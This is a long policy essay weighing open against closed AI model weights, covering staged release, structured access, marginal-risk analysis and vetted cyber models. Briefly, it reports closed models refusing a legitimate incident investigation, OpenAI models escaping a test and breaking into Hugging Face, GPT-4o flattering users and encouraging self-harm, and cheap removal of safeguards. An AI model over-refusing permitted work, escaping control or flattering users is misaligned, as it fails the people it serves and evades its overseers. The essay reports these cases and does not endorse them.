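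If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea, a group of ten has about a 65% chance that at least one member will find it. When everyone has published their work and only one idea is missing, the group is about 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. When five ideas are missing, it is nearly 12,000 times as likely. Bostrom says the model is too simple to be realistic, but it shows how secrecy could concentrate power in the largest laboratories.

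He doesn't recommend secrecy in general. In the near term he favors almost any increase in openness, because it spreads existing technology. He considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. Outside examination may help safety in particular, because developers can easily fool themselves about how safe their systems are. A developer could also start open and close later, but then nobody could treat its early openness as a firm promise to share.

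Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about this within the AI safety community and called the fear of concentrated power justified.

### The view among laboratory leaders

Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind, made the safety case to Elon Musk in an email three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the message from a document in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety, and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to a blog post, mentioned other considerations without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. His warning led Sutskever to explain what the "open" in OpenAI meant.

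Hassabis had an interest in the answer because DeepMind stood to lose some of its advantage if a well-funded rival gave its research away. The email shows that the safety argument was made before companies sold chatbots, but it does not show whether safety or competition mattered more to him.

By 2023 Sutskever was stating the view in public. Just after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told The Verge, "Flat out, we were wrong" about sharing research (Fortune, 2023). He said that open-sourcing made no sense if AI was going to be extremely powerful, and expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. In 2026, however, dozens of companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter defending open weights.

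Sutskever explained the trade-off more fully in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said the reason to open-source AI was to prevent its builders from concentrating power. He thought open-sourcing was a great thing at lower levels of capability but would become "obviously irresponsible" at some higher level, for example when an AI could set up and run a biological laboratory by itself. The interviewer asked whether safety or the need for money had made OpenAI close its models. Sutskever replied that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was in a "competitive phase". His answer is good evidence about OpenAI's motives at the time, because the safety explanation would have been more flattering.

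### Anthropic's position in July 2026

The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict open weights, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

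In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models are "a public good" when they lack dangerous capabilities. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Open weights are irrelevant to that risk, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret.

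His second fear is misuse and models that do not behave as intended. He thinks open-weight models potentially carry more of this risk, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks for three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
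- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Amodei says this can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, and says that testing would have to be global to work.

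Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks testing should determine whether open models are riskier and that new training methods may make them safer.

Critics reply that chip controls mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

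### Whose business the measures protect

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Yann LeCun used to lead AI research at Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. In November 2026, he went further and claimed that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal", but the post NDTV quotes gives no evidence about Amodei's motives.

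Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". His opposition to a measure that would help his company counts in his favour. However, he does not address how far the measures he supports, chip controls and action against distillation, would protect Anthropic. They would slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, so Anthropic could keep its lead for longer and charge more, whatever Amodei's goal is.

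Applying the same test to every model would also affect open and closed developers differently. If an open and a closed model could both help someone make a biological weapon, the closed model's developer could add a classifier and retake the test, but the open model's developer has no safeguard that users cannot remove. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails, or who should decide which models are capable enough to need testing. If failed models could not be released, the test would effectively ban some open-weight models, which might be justified but would still remove competitors.

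Anthropic's salespeople are also less careful than Amodei, its chief executive. In October 2026, when Anthropic was expected to list its shares, its head of international business, Guillaume Princen, said of open models that "by definition, there's more risk with them" (Bergen and Mackenzie, *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*). Three months earlier, Amodei had written that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and nobody should decide it in advance.

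Anthropic's commercial interest does not make Amodei's argument false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, supports what he says about recall, safeguards and monitoring, so people can accept those parts of his argument without trusting Anthropic. They have more reason to look for independent evidence on how dangerous a particular model is and whether it would help attackers more than defenders.

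### Which models the argument covers

The safety argument justifies withholding a model's weights if the model would add a serious danger, attackers could not get similar help elsewhere, and closed access would keep the capability from many of them. A model that adds nothing to what attackers can already do does not meet the first condition. A former flagship no longer meets the second condition once someone publishes an equally capable model.

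Keeping a model closed mostly gives defenders time, and Amodei's own example shows that it may not give them much. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, whereas he expects a defence against an engineered virus to take several years. A company cannot make up that difference by withholding its own weights if others publish theirs, which helps explain why he wants the tests to be mandatory and global.

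The argument also allows options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* accepts that nobody can contain a model after its release, but rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Bostrom, Sutskever and Amodei all see value in openness where the danger is low. A company that keeps all its models closed needs a commercial reason for closing those that add no serious danger.

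## The case for openness as a safety measure

Many supporters of open weights argue that publishing weights makes the world safer, not only that most models are harmless enough to publish. They give three reasons: more people can find and fix a model's flaws, defenders get tools as good as the attackers', and society does not depend on a few companies whose failure, or capture by a government, would affect everyone. One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false, since a model could be easy to examine and still help attackers more than defenders.

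### The letter of July 2026

All three appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter of 24 July 2026 that Microsoft organised against restrictions on open weights. Much of the letter is the economic case for open weights, and Amodei largely accepts that case.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot control weights it has released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to attacks. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since attackers can breach or misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If society relies on only a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

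The signatories argue against a ban. Their strongest claim is that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They do not claim that every developer should publish its weights, or that an open model is always safer than an equally capable closed one, so OpenAI and Google could sign without changing how they release their flagship models.

The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits closed models better than open ones, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after the harm has occurred.

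The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 signatories at the launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the total at 235 by 2 August, and a later list has about 270 names. That list does not include Anthropic, Apple, the research institute Ai2 or the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models. A missing name does not prove opposition, since Ai2 publishes far more about its models than most of the signatories do.

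A company's source of income helps to predict its position on open-weight models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model that people run. The editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* in the Hindustan Times adds that Meta could undercut closed rivals with its free Llama models without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI and Google opposed a crackdown that would have hurt their cheaper competitors, which is some evidence that they weren't acting only out of self-interest. However, they gave up little by signing the letter, because it doesn't commit them to anything and both already publish smaller open-weight models.

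Some signatories don't sell chips or cloud services. They include Mozilla, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and Interconnects AI, the company behind Nathan Lambert's newsletter. But EleutherAI's research and much of Lambert's career depend on open models, so they still have a stake. EleutherAI and Mozilla are also part of the wider campaign, as partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days after the letter.

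### Many eyes and the comparison with software

Programmers say that many eyes make all bugs shallow, meaning that if enough people can read a program, somebody will spot each fault. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied this idea to AI in a July 2024 letter that accompanied a release of Llama. As Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) recount in *Open-Access AI*, he compared Llama to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's web servers. He predicted that open models would overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken closed versions of Unix. He also argued that open models would be safer, a stronger claim than that their benefits outweighed any extra risk. A year later, he was more cautious, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.

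Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* similarly claims that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Its 1,821 signatories include Bruce Schneier, a security expert who was not selling an AI model.

To test the comparison, suppose an open-source web server has a fault that lets strangers read users' passwords. An outsider who notices it can read the code, find the lines responsible and rewrite them. She sends the correction to the project's maintainers in what programmers call a pull request. The maintainers check it and add it to the next version, which people running the server then install.

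Suppose an open-weight model sometimes tells people that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. Outsiders are well placed to discover this, because they can question the model as often as their hardware allows and inspect its internal workings. Dealing with the error once they have found it is much harder.

The cause of a model's mistake is hard to find because it lies in the combined effect of billions of numbers rather than in a line of code, and researchers can only partly interpret those numbers. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The overuse may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders who cannot see the data can only guess.

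Outsiders can try to fix the model's errors about medicines by fine-tuning it on correct answers, but they cannot be sure that this won't change its other behaviour. Without the training data and code, they cannot retrain it from scratch. Nobel and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have no real equivalent of a pull request, because nobody can confidently propose an improvement without being able to predict its effects.

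The developer of a faulty model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep running. This is also true of other software, and many people never install updates. But a fault in a web server usually puts its owner at risk, so she has a reason to update it. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime has a reason to keep the version that gives it, or to remove the safeguards from the new one, which Nobel and colleagues estimate costs less than $200.

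In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can find serious faults in a closed model, at least when the fault shows in its answers.

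When a project's maintainers will not fix something, software developers can also fork it, which means copying the code and taking it in a new direction. Apple built Darwin, the basis of macOS, partly from other people's open-source code. People can adapt Llama 2 too, but without its training data they could not have turned it into Llama 3 and had to wait for Meta to release it.

The comparison with open-source software holds best for finding faults. It also applies to the freedom to adapt a model and keep using it, but mostly doesn't apply to the shared repair of a common version. It works better for fully open models such as Olmo 3, because outsiders can look for the cause of a fault in the training data, remove it and retrain the model. However, while a volunteer can often correct a program in an afternoon, retraining a large model takes a great deal of computing power.

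### Tools for defenders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. Its security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried closed commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

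The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours when it would usually take days, and none of the passwords and keys in the logs left the company. The closed models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). The attacking agents ran on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, that had escaped from a test.

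The attack is a strong example for supporters of open weights because it came from models with unpublished weights, and the victim investigated it with a downloadable model. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* presents the attack as proof that defenders need open models.

Hugging Face itself was more careful, writing that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, even though its business depends on open ones. A trusted-access programme could have let its investigators use a closed model without the usual blocks, if it had approved them in time. But using that model would still have sent the stolen credentials off Hugging Face's own machines, unless the provider also let the company run the model there.

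The example also does not show whether publishing a more dangerous model would help defenders overall. That depends heavily on whether attackers can already use an equally capable model. If they can, publishing another one gives them little and may give defenders a lot. Otherwise, publication gives both sides the new ability at once. The letter's signatories assume that attackers already have such a model when they write about a world in which attackers use advanced AI.

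EleutherAI made the same assumption when it defended releasing large language models a few years earlier. Several well-funded organisations were already building such models. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought it was futile to try to keep the technology from them. It concluded that the best response was to help everyone else study and use it.

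This is a good argument if the most dangerous people are also well funded. A state intelligence agency that can train its own model gains little from a free one. The argument fails for Amodei's biological example, in which a model lets an untrained person do what only an expert could do before. That person depends on the model, so withholding it would not be futile. For much the same reason, Amodei rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

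Thinking Machines, a developer that favours open weights, warns in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories. The paper also asks whether society will be safer when open-weight models give everyone superhuman cybersecurity skills.

### Depending on a few providers

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed the danger of relying on one provider. The White House told Anthropic about a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A hospital that had built its record-keeping on Fable would have had to switch to another model or wait, while one with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it.

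Of the three arguments for openness, this is the hardest to dispute, because it follows directly from having the weights. A copy already running elsewhere keeps running if the provider goes bankrupt, changes its prices or receives a government order. The Hindustan Times similarly argues that a country with a single foreign supplier can lose its AI overnight if another government decides to switch it off.

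Having a copy of a model protects its owner against losing the model, but not against faults in it. Suppose hospitals use five models that different teams built separately, each with a 1% chance of containing the same kind of serious hidden fault. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five models are faulty is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. If every hospital instead runs a copy of one model, the probability that all the copies have the fault is 1%, however many companies host them. Real models share training data and methods, so their faults are not fully independent, but the number of separately built models still matters more than the number of copies.

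Open weights could increase that number by making it easier for new developers to start, or reduce it if most developers adapt the same few free models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight in August 2026. Seven of the eight came from China. The Chinese government could not switch off copies already downloaded, but it could stop its companies from publishing new models. Competition between closed providers also gives customers some protection, though less against a government with power over all of them.

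Openness is also a mixed protection against capture. Axios reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the two fought over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If one company controlled all the best models, a government would need to win only one such fight to use them however it liked. Open weights make it less important who controls a particular company, but they also let a government download a model and use it without any provider being able to refuse.

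### Open research without open weights

People often use "openness" for both open weights and open research. Open research means publishing how developers train and test models, what data they use and what they learn about safety. A developer can offer either without the other. Anthropic keeps its weights closed, but it worked with the research company AE Studio on training methods that Amodei thinks may make open-weight models safer, and he cites the results in Anthropic's statement. People can download the models in the sixteen open releases that Mozilla examined, but not the full recipe for their data.

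Research on filtering training data shows why this gap matters for safety. Developers can try to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the data so that the model never learns it and users cannot easily restore it. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and a study of gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. They found it hard to tell why the results differed, because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. Anyone can download the gpt-oss weights, but this information cannot be read from them.

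Casper and 21 co-authors, including researchers from Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute, conclude that managing the risks of open-weight models will require openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Someone can consistently support open research and oppose publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Publishing a good method for filtering data helps every developer that adopts it, closed or open, without giving anyone a working model. A developer can also decide whether to publish each finding separately, whereas publishing weights releases the dangerous knowledge along with the useful knowledge.

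Publishing research also has risks. A developer cannot take back a paper any more than it can take back released weights, and a paper on how to train more capable models may help a careless rival. Publishing is therefore easiest to defend for safety research, such as tests, filters and reports of failures.

Closed models are a problem mainly because researchers need models to study. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the US Senate that the group's founders thought the decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on the technology's abilities, limits and biases. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights. Some of that research could use modest models such as Pythia, a family of models in different sizes that EleutherAI published for scientists. But to study behaviours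 that appear only in the most capable models, researchers need access to those models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a nearly frontier-level model.

Lambert wants both kinds of openness, mainly for scientific reasons. In his October 2026 lecture at Harvard, he argued that AI needs more openness to foster safety and long-term innovation. But he doesn't believe open models will ever catch up with closed ones, and told Turing Post that they would drive the next ten years of AI research. On that view, researchers need strong open models but don't need the strongest model to be open.

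Several of the July letter's requests also fit open research. The signatories ask the government to give researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. The government could do both even if no company published the weights of a frontier model.

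## The case for setting access by capability and evidence

Some researchers think access to a model should depend on what it can do and how much danger it would add, rather than on a general choice between open and closed. A developer might publish the weights of one model, offer a second through an API and restrict a third to vetted customers. The developer might also change a model's access after learning more about it.

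People on both sides already accept part of this approach. Amodei wants models tested to determine which are too dangerous to release, and the signatories of the July letter want protections tied to demonstrated harms. The harder problem is what to do with a new model before anyone has much evidence about it.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI faced this problem in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on text from eight million web pages. On familiar subjects, the model produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Amodei and his OpenAI colleagues wrote that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

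OpenAI therefore published a version less than a tenth of the size and held back the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped few would at first, which would give people time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November. Some of what it and its outside research partners found in the meantime was worrying:

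- In one group of readers surveyed by researchers at Cornell, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

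The last figure is strict because most text online was written by people. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 95 of the machine-written articles, but also 495 written by people.

OpenAI nevertheless published the full model in November. When the Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10, it scored 6.91, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already available. Publishing it would therefore add little to what a propagandist could do. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2.

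Many researchers had thought the caution unnecessary from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics working on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI had withheld it to attract media attention. Oren Etzioni, whose research institute released its own model in stages, applauded the intention but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

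In April 2026, Altman agreed that the worry about GPT-2 had obviously been misplaced. But he credited that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, in which a company releases increasingly capable systems so that society can understand and adapt to each one. He called this approach one of the most important things OpenAI had worked out.

Altman is probably right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but that makes it a weak test of staged release, because a careless release would also have turned out well. His lesson also suits OpenAI's business, since a company that deploys step by step always has a new product to sell. The better evidence is that OpenAI learned things between stages that affected its decision, such as how little the last version added.

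### Structured access

A serious weakness of staged release is that the developer cannot reverse any stage. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a way around this in *Structured Access* (2022). He classifies GPT-2's release as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because OpenAI chose which files to share but had no control over anyone who received them.

Withholding some of a model's files rarely prevents bad uses while allowing good ones. Microsoft's researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People could use the model only if they found a substitute for that code, and then they could use it for anything. Shevlane argues that there is no intermediate point at which people know just enough to do only good.

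His solution starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information and a tool. People can copy and share them, or run them to do work. A developer that hosts the model can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA already work this way, since customers get the DNA but not the machine that makes it.

The developer needs two kinds of control. One kind, use controls, determines who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or simply refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

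Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from bypassing the controls on use. The developer secures the weights against theft and limits the number of requests to make the model harder to copy by distillation.

Developers can build some controls into a model that people download. Researchers have trained models that work well only with a secret key, and others whose performance collapses if anyone alters the weights. But Shevlane considers this approach "an uphill struggle", so his method works best with closed weights. It does not specify which models need strict controls and which need hardly any.

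### Measuring what a release adds

To decide that, a developer has to know how much danger a release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, sets out six steps for estimating this marginal risk:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and how they would do it. A lone hacker and a state agency have very different resources, so "cyberattacks" is too vague.
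2. **Describe the existing risk.** People already send fraudulent emails and fake photographs, and the analyst has to know how much of this happens without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These include technical measures such as spam filters, and laws such as those against distributing images of child abuse.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst asks what open models add, given the existing risks and defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. The comparison can also be with a hosted model, whose safeguards may be worse than people assume.
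5. **Consider new defences.** People will respond to a new threat, sometimes by using the same models, so today's defences are not the whole answer.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** An estimate may depend on how fast models improve or how quickly criminals adopt them.

Kapoor and Bommasani's co-authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which publish, host or campaign for open models. But the method does not always favour openness, as the paper's two worked examples show.

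The first case is software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers and defenders had used such tools for years, and in early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws. Defenders could also run the same tools on their own systems first. The authors therefore judged the marginal risk low, provided that defenders continued to have better tools and invested in using them. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so the risk needs to be reassessed.

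The second case is sexual images of real people, made without their consent. People could already fake these with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill produce convincing images of a particular person. Some of the models run on a phone, their safeguards are easy to remove, and there had already been victims. The authors judged the marginal risk considerable. Since nobody could recall the models, they thought it more realistic to target the distribution of the images and of models adapted to make them.

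The paper applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. It notes that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not by itself demonstrate a greater risk.

The authors acknowledge that the method does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline also matters. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that people comparing risks need a shared baseline and often struggle to establish one.

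The baseline for measuring the risk a model adds can also rise with each release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that is slightly more useful to an attacker than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release added little, even though together they may have added a great deal. An estimate of the risk from a single release therefore needs to come with some limit on the total.

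### The NTIA report and current US policy

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used marginal risk in a 2024 report on open weights. The agency considered restricting weights, promoting openness, or monitoring the models and preparing to act. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring and advised the government not to restrict the weights of the models then available.

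NTIA's recommendation was deliberately provisional. The agency wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to respond quickly, possibly by limiting access to later models. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA was cautious about its own conclusions because nobody could reliably predict what future models would do, and even with a perfect prediction, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

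The government still does not restrict open weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials told the leading companies how the testing would work. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the review covers only the most powerful closed models, at least for now. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open-weight models are also exempt and described the exemption as a setback for Amodei.

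The White House has also discussed making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because disclosure would discourage that use without a new restriction, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

The testing programme only partly fits the capability view. It selects closed models by capability, specifically their skill at cyberattacks, but exempts open models because of how their developers release them. On Kapoor and Bommasani's reasoning, an equally capable open model would need at least as much testing, since nobody can withdraw it after release. A practical defence of the exemption is that open models are usually less capable than closed ones, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers. Officials may also review open models later if their capabilities jump, according to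 Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

### When it pays to wait

The decision to publish a model's weights depends on the size of the danger and on what others have already published. In an invented example, a developer can publish the weights now, or host the model for a year and then publish them if the model proves safe. Open weights bring 10 units of benefit a year for five years, beyond what people would gain from the hosted model.

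With probability p, a dangerous capability comes to light after one year. If the weights are public by then, the harm costs 2,000 units. If the developer is still hosting the model, it withdraws it and the harm costs only 100. The expected values are:

- Publish now: 50 − 2,000p
- Host for a year, then publish if safe: 40(1 − p) − 100p

The second line starts from 40 because the public loses the first year's benefit. Waiting is better when 1,860p is greater than 10, so when p exceeds about 0.5%. If p is 1%, for instance, publishing now is worth 30 units and waiting is worth 38.6.

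Now suppose that other developers have already published equivalent models. An attacker could use one of those instead, so both harms from this release fall to a tenth of their earlier values. Publishing now is worth 50 − 200p, and waiting is worth 40(1 − p) − 10p. Waiting is now better only if p exceeds about 7%. If p is 1%, the developer should publish at once, even though the model is the same.

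The example assumes that a year of hosting always reveals the danger. If hosting reveals it only half the time, and the rest of the time the developer publishes the dangerous model and causes the full 2,000 units of harm, the original threshold roughly doubles, to 1.1%. Better testing therefore makes waiting more worthwhile.

Existing tests may not be good enough to base access decisions on. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already made public, would help a modestly funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction.

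A developer also cannot measure p to within half a percentage point. Two reasonable people could estimate it at 0.2% and 2%, and they would reach opposite conclusions from the example. The calculation is still useful because it shows that they disagree about p, not about the value of openness.

### Vetted access to cyber models

Companies now apply these ideas most strictly to cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Claude Mythos Preview model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. It offered the model to a handful of partners through a scheme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public.

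Zhang gives Mythos as an example of the "if-then" safety policies that many developers have adopted. The developer decides in advance which restrictions will follow if a model passes a certain level of dangerous ability. Passing one level may limit the model to verified users, and passing a higher one may rule out public release. Zhang cautions that nobody has really tested whether companies would keep to such policies under pressure.

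Daybreak is OpenAI's equivalent of Glasswing. Its tier for the most sensitive work, Daybreak Red, is for authorised security specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses. The broadcaster CNA reported that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave some of these customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

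The results explain both the caution and the demand. OpenAI said its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as highly severe. The model also helped them write working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers with proposed fixes. Someone with the same model and malicious intent could have kept the attacks instead of reporting the flaws.

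Vetted defenders may still not get the best tool. Other approved Daybreak Red customers received the older GPT-5.6 Cyber on the same day and have to wait for GPT-6 Cyber. Companies' safeguards can also make a model less useful to the people who most need it, as Hugging Face found in July when closed models refused to analyse an attack on its systems.

OpenAI is widening access in steps, and plans to give GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. It says it is seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by groups that want to distil its models. Such attempts are a good reason to check customers carefully, but a weaker reason to give an older model to customers who have already passed the check, unless OpenAI uses the delay to learn something from the first group.

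### A proposal for three tiers

Glasswing and Daybreak are companies' own arrangements. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a general system that public bodies would run. Both work at the SAFE AI Foundation, which also developed the limit on AI capability that they combine with their proposal. They divide AI systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Access |
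|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning about AI and how to use it | Open to everyone, anonymously and with open weights |
| 2 | Research, development and business | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises; weights sometimes open |
| 3 | The most capable or consequential systems | Vetted organisations only, with full records; no public weights |

An independent body would assess each system's capability, its ability to act without supervision, its intended field, and its declared use and safety record. The body would assign a tier for each of these four criteria and place the system in the highest. An AI teaching assistant that could also carry out long tasks by itself would not stay in Tier 1 just because its maker called it educational. Within a tier, access would be wider for models whose safeguards survive attempts to remove them.

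This rule is simple and hard to evade, but it can be much too strict. A small model for looking up passages in aircraft repair manuals might be no more dangerous than a search engine. If its developer offered it for everyday use in aviation, the rule would put it in Tier 3, and nobody could publish its weights.

Toh and Jain also state the principle mathematically. The permitted breadth of access runs from 0 (none) to 1 (anonymous download), and must never rise as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase. This gives the direction of the relationship but not its size, so two regulators could both follow the rule and still disagree about every model. Toh and Jain concede that the system would depend on new evaluation methods and on cooperation between countries, and that some developers would publish anyway.

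### Who decides who is trusted

Every scheme of this kind needs someone to decide who is trustworthy, and whoever decides will have interests of their own. If a company decides, it can favour its best customers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to often included large business customers. A volunteer who maintains a small program used in thousands of products may need the model more than a bank does, but may have nobody to vouch for her.

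A government that controlled access would create different problems, since it could refuse a political opponent or a foreign hospital. CNBC reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had begun to dictate who could use the latest models, though a White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases. People can use open-weight models without asking a company or a government for permission.

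Shevlane replies that publishing a model spreads power less than people think. Each person can use the model as they like but has no say in how anyone else uses it. Those who already have power may also gain the most. When handcuffs become widely available, for example, the police can make more use of them than anyone else can. Similarly, an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on her boss.

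This is a fair objection to calling open weights democratic, but it does little to help the volunteer. If a company refuses her access, she can't use the model or influence the rules.

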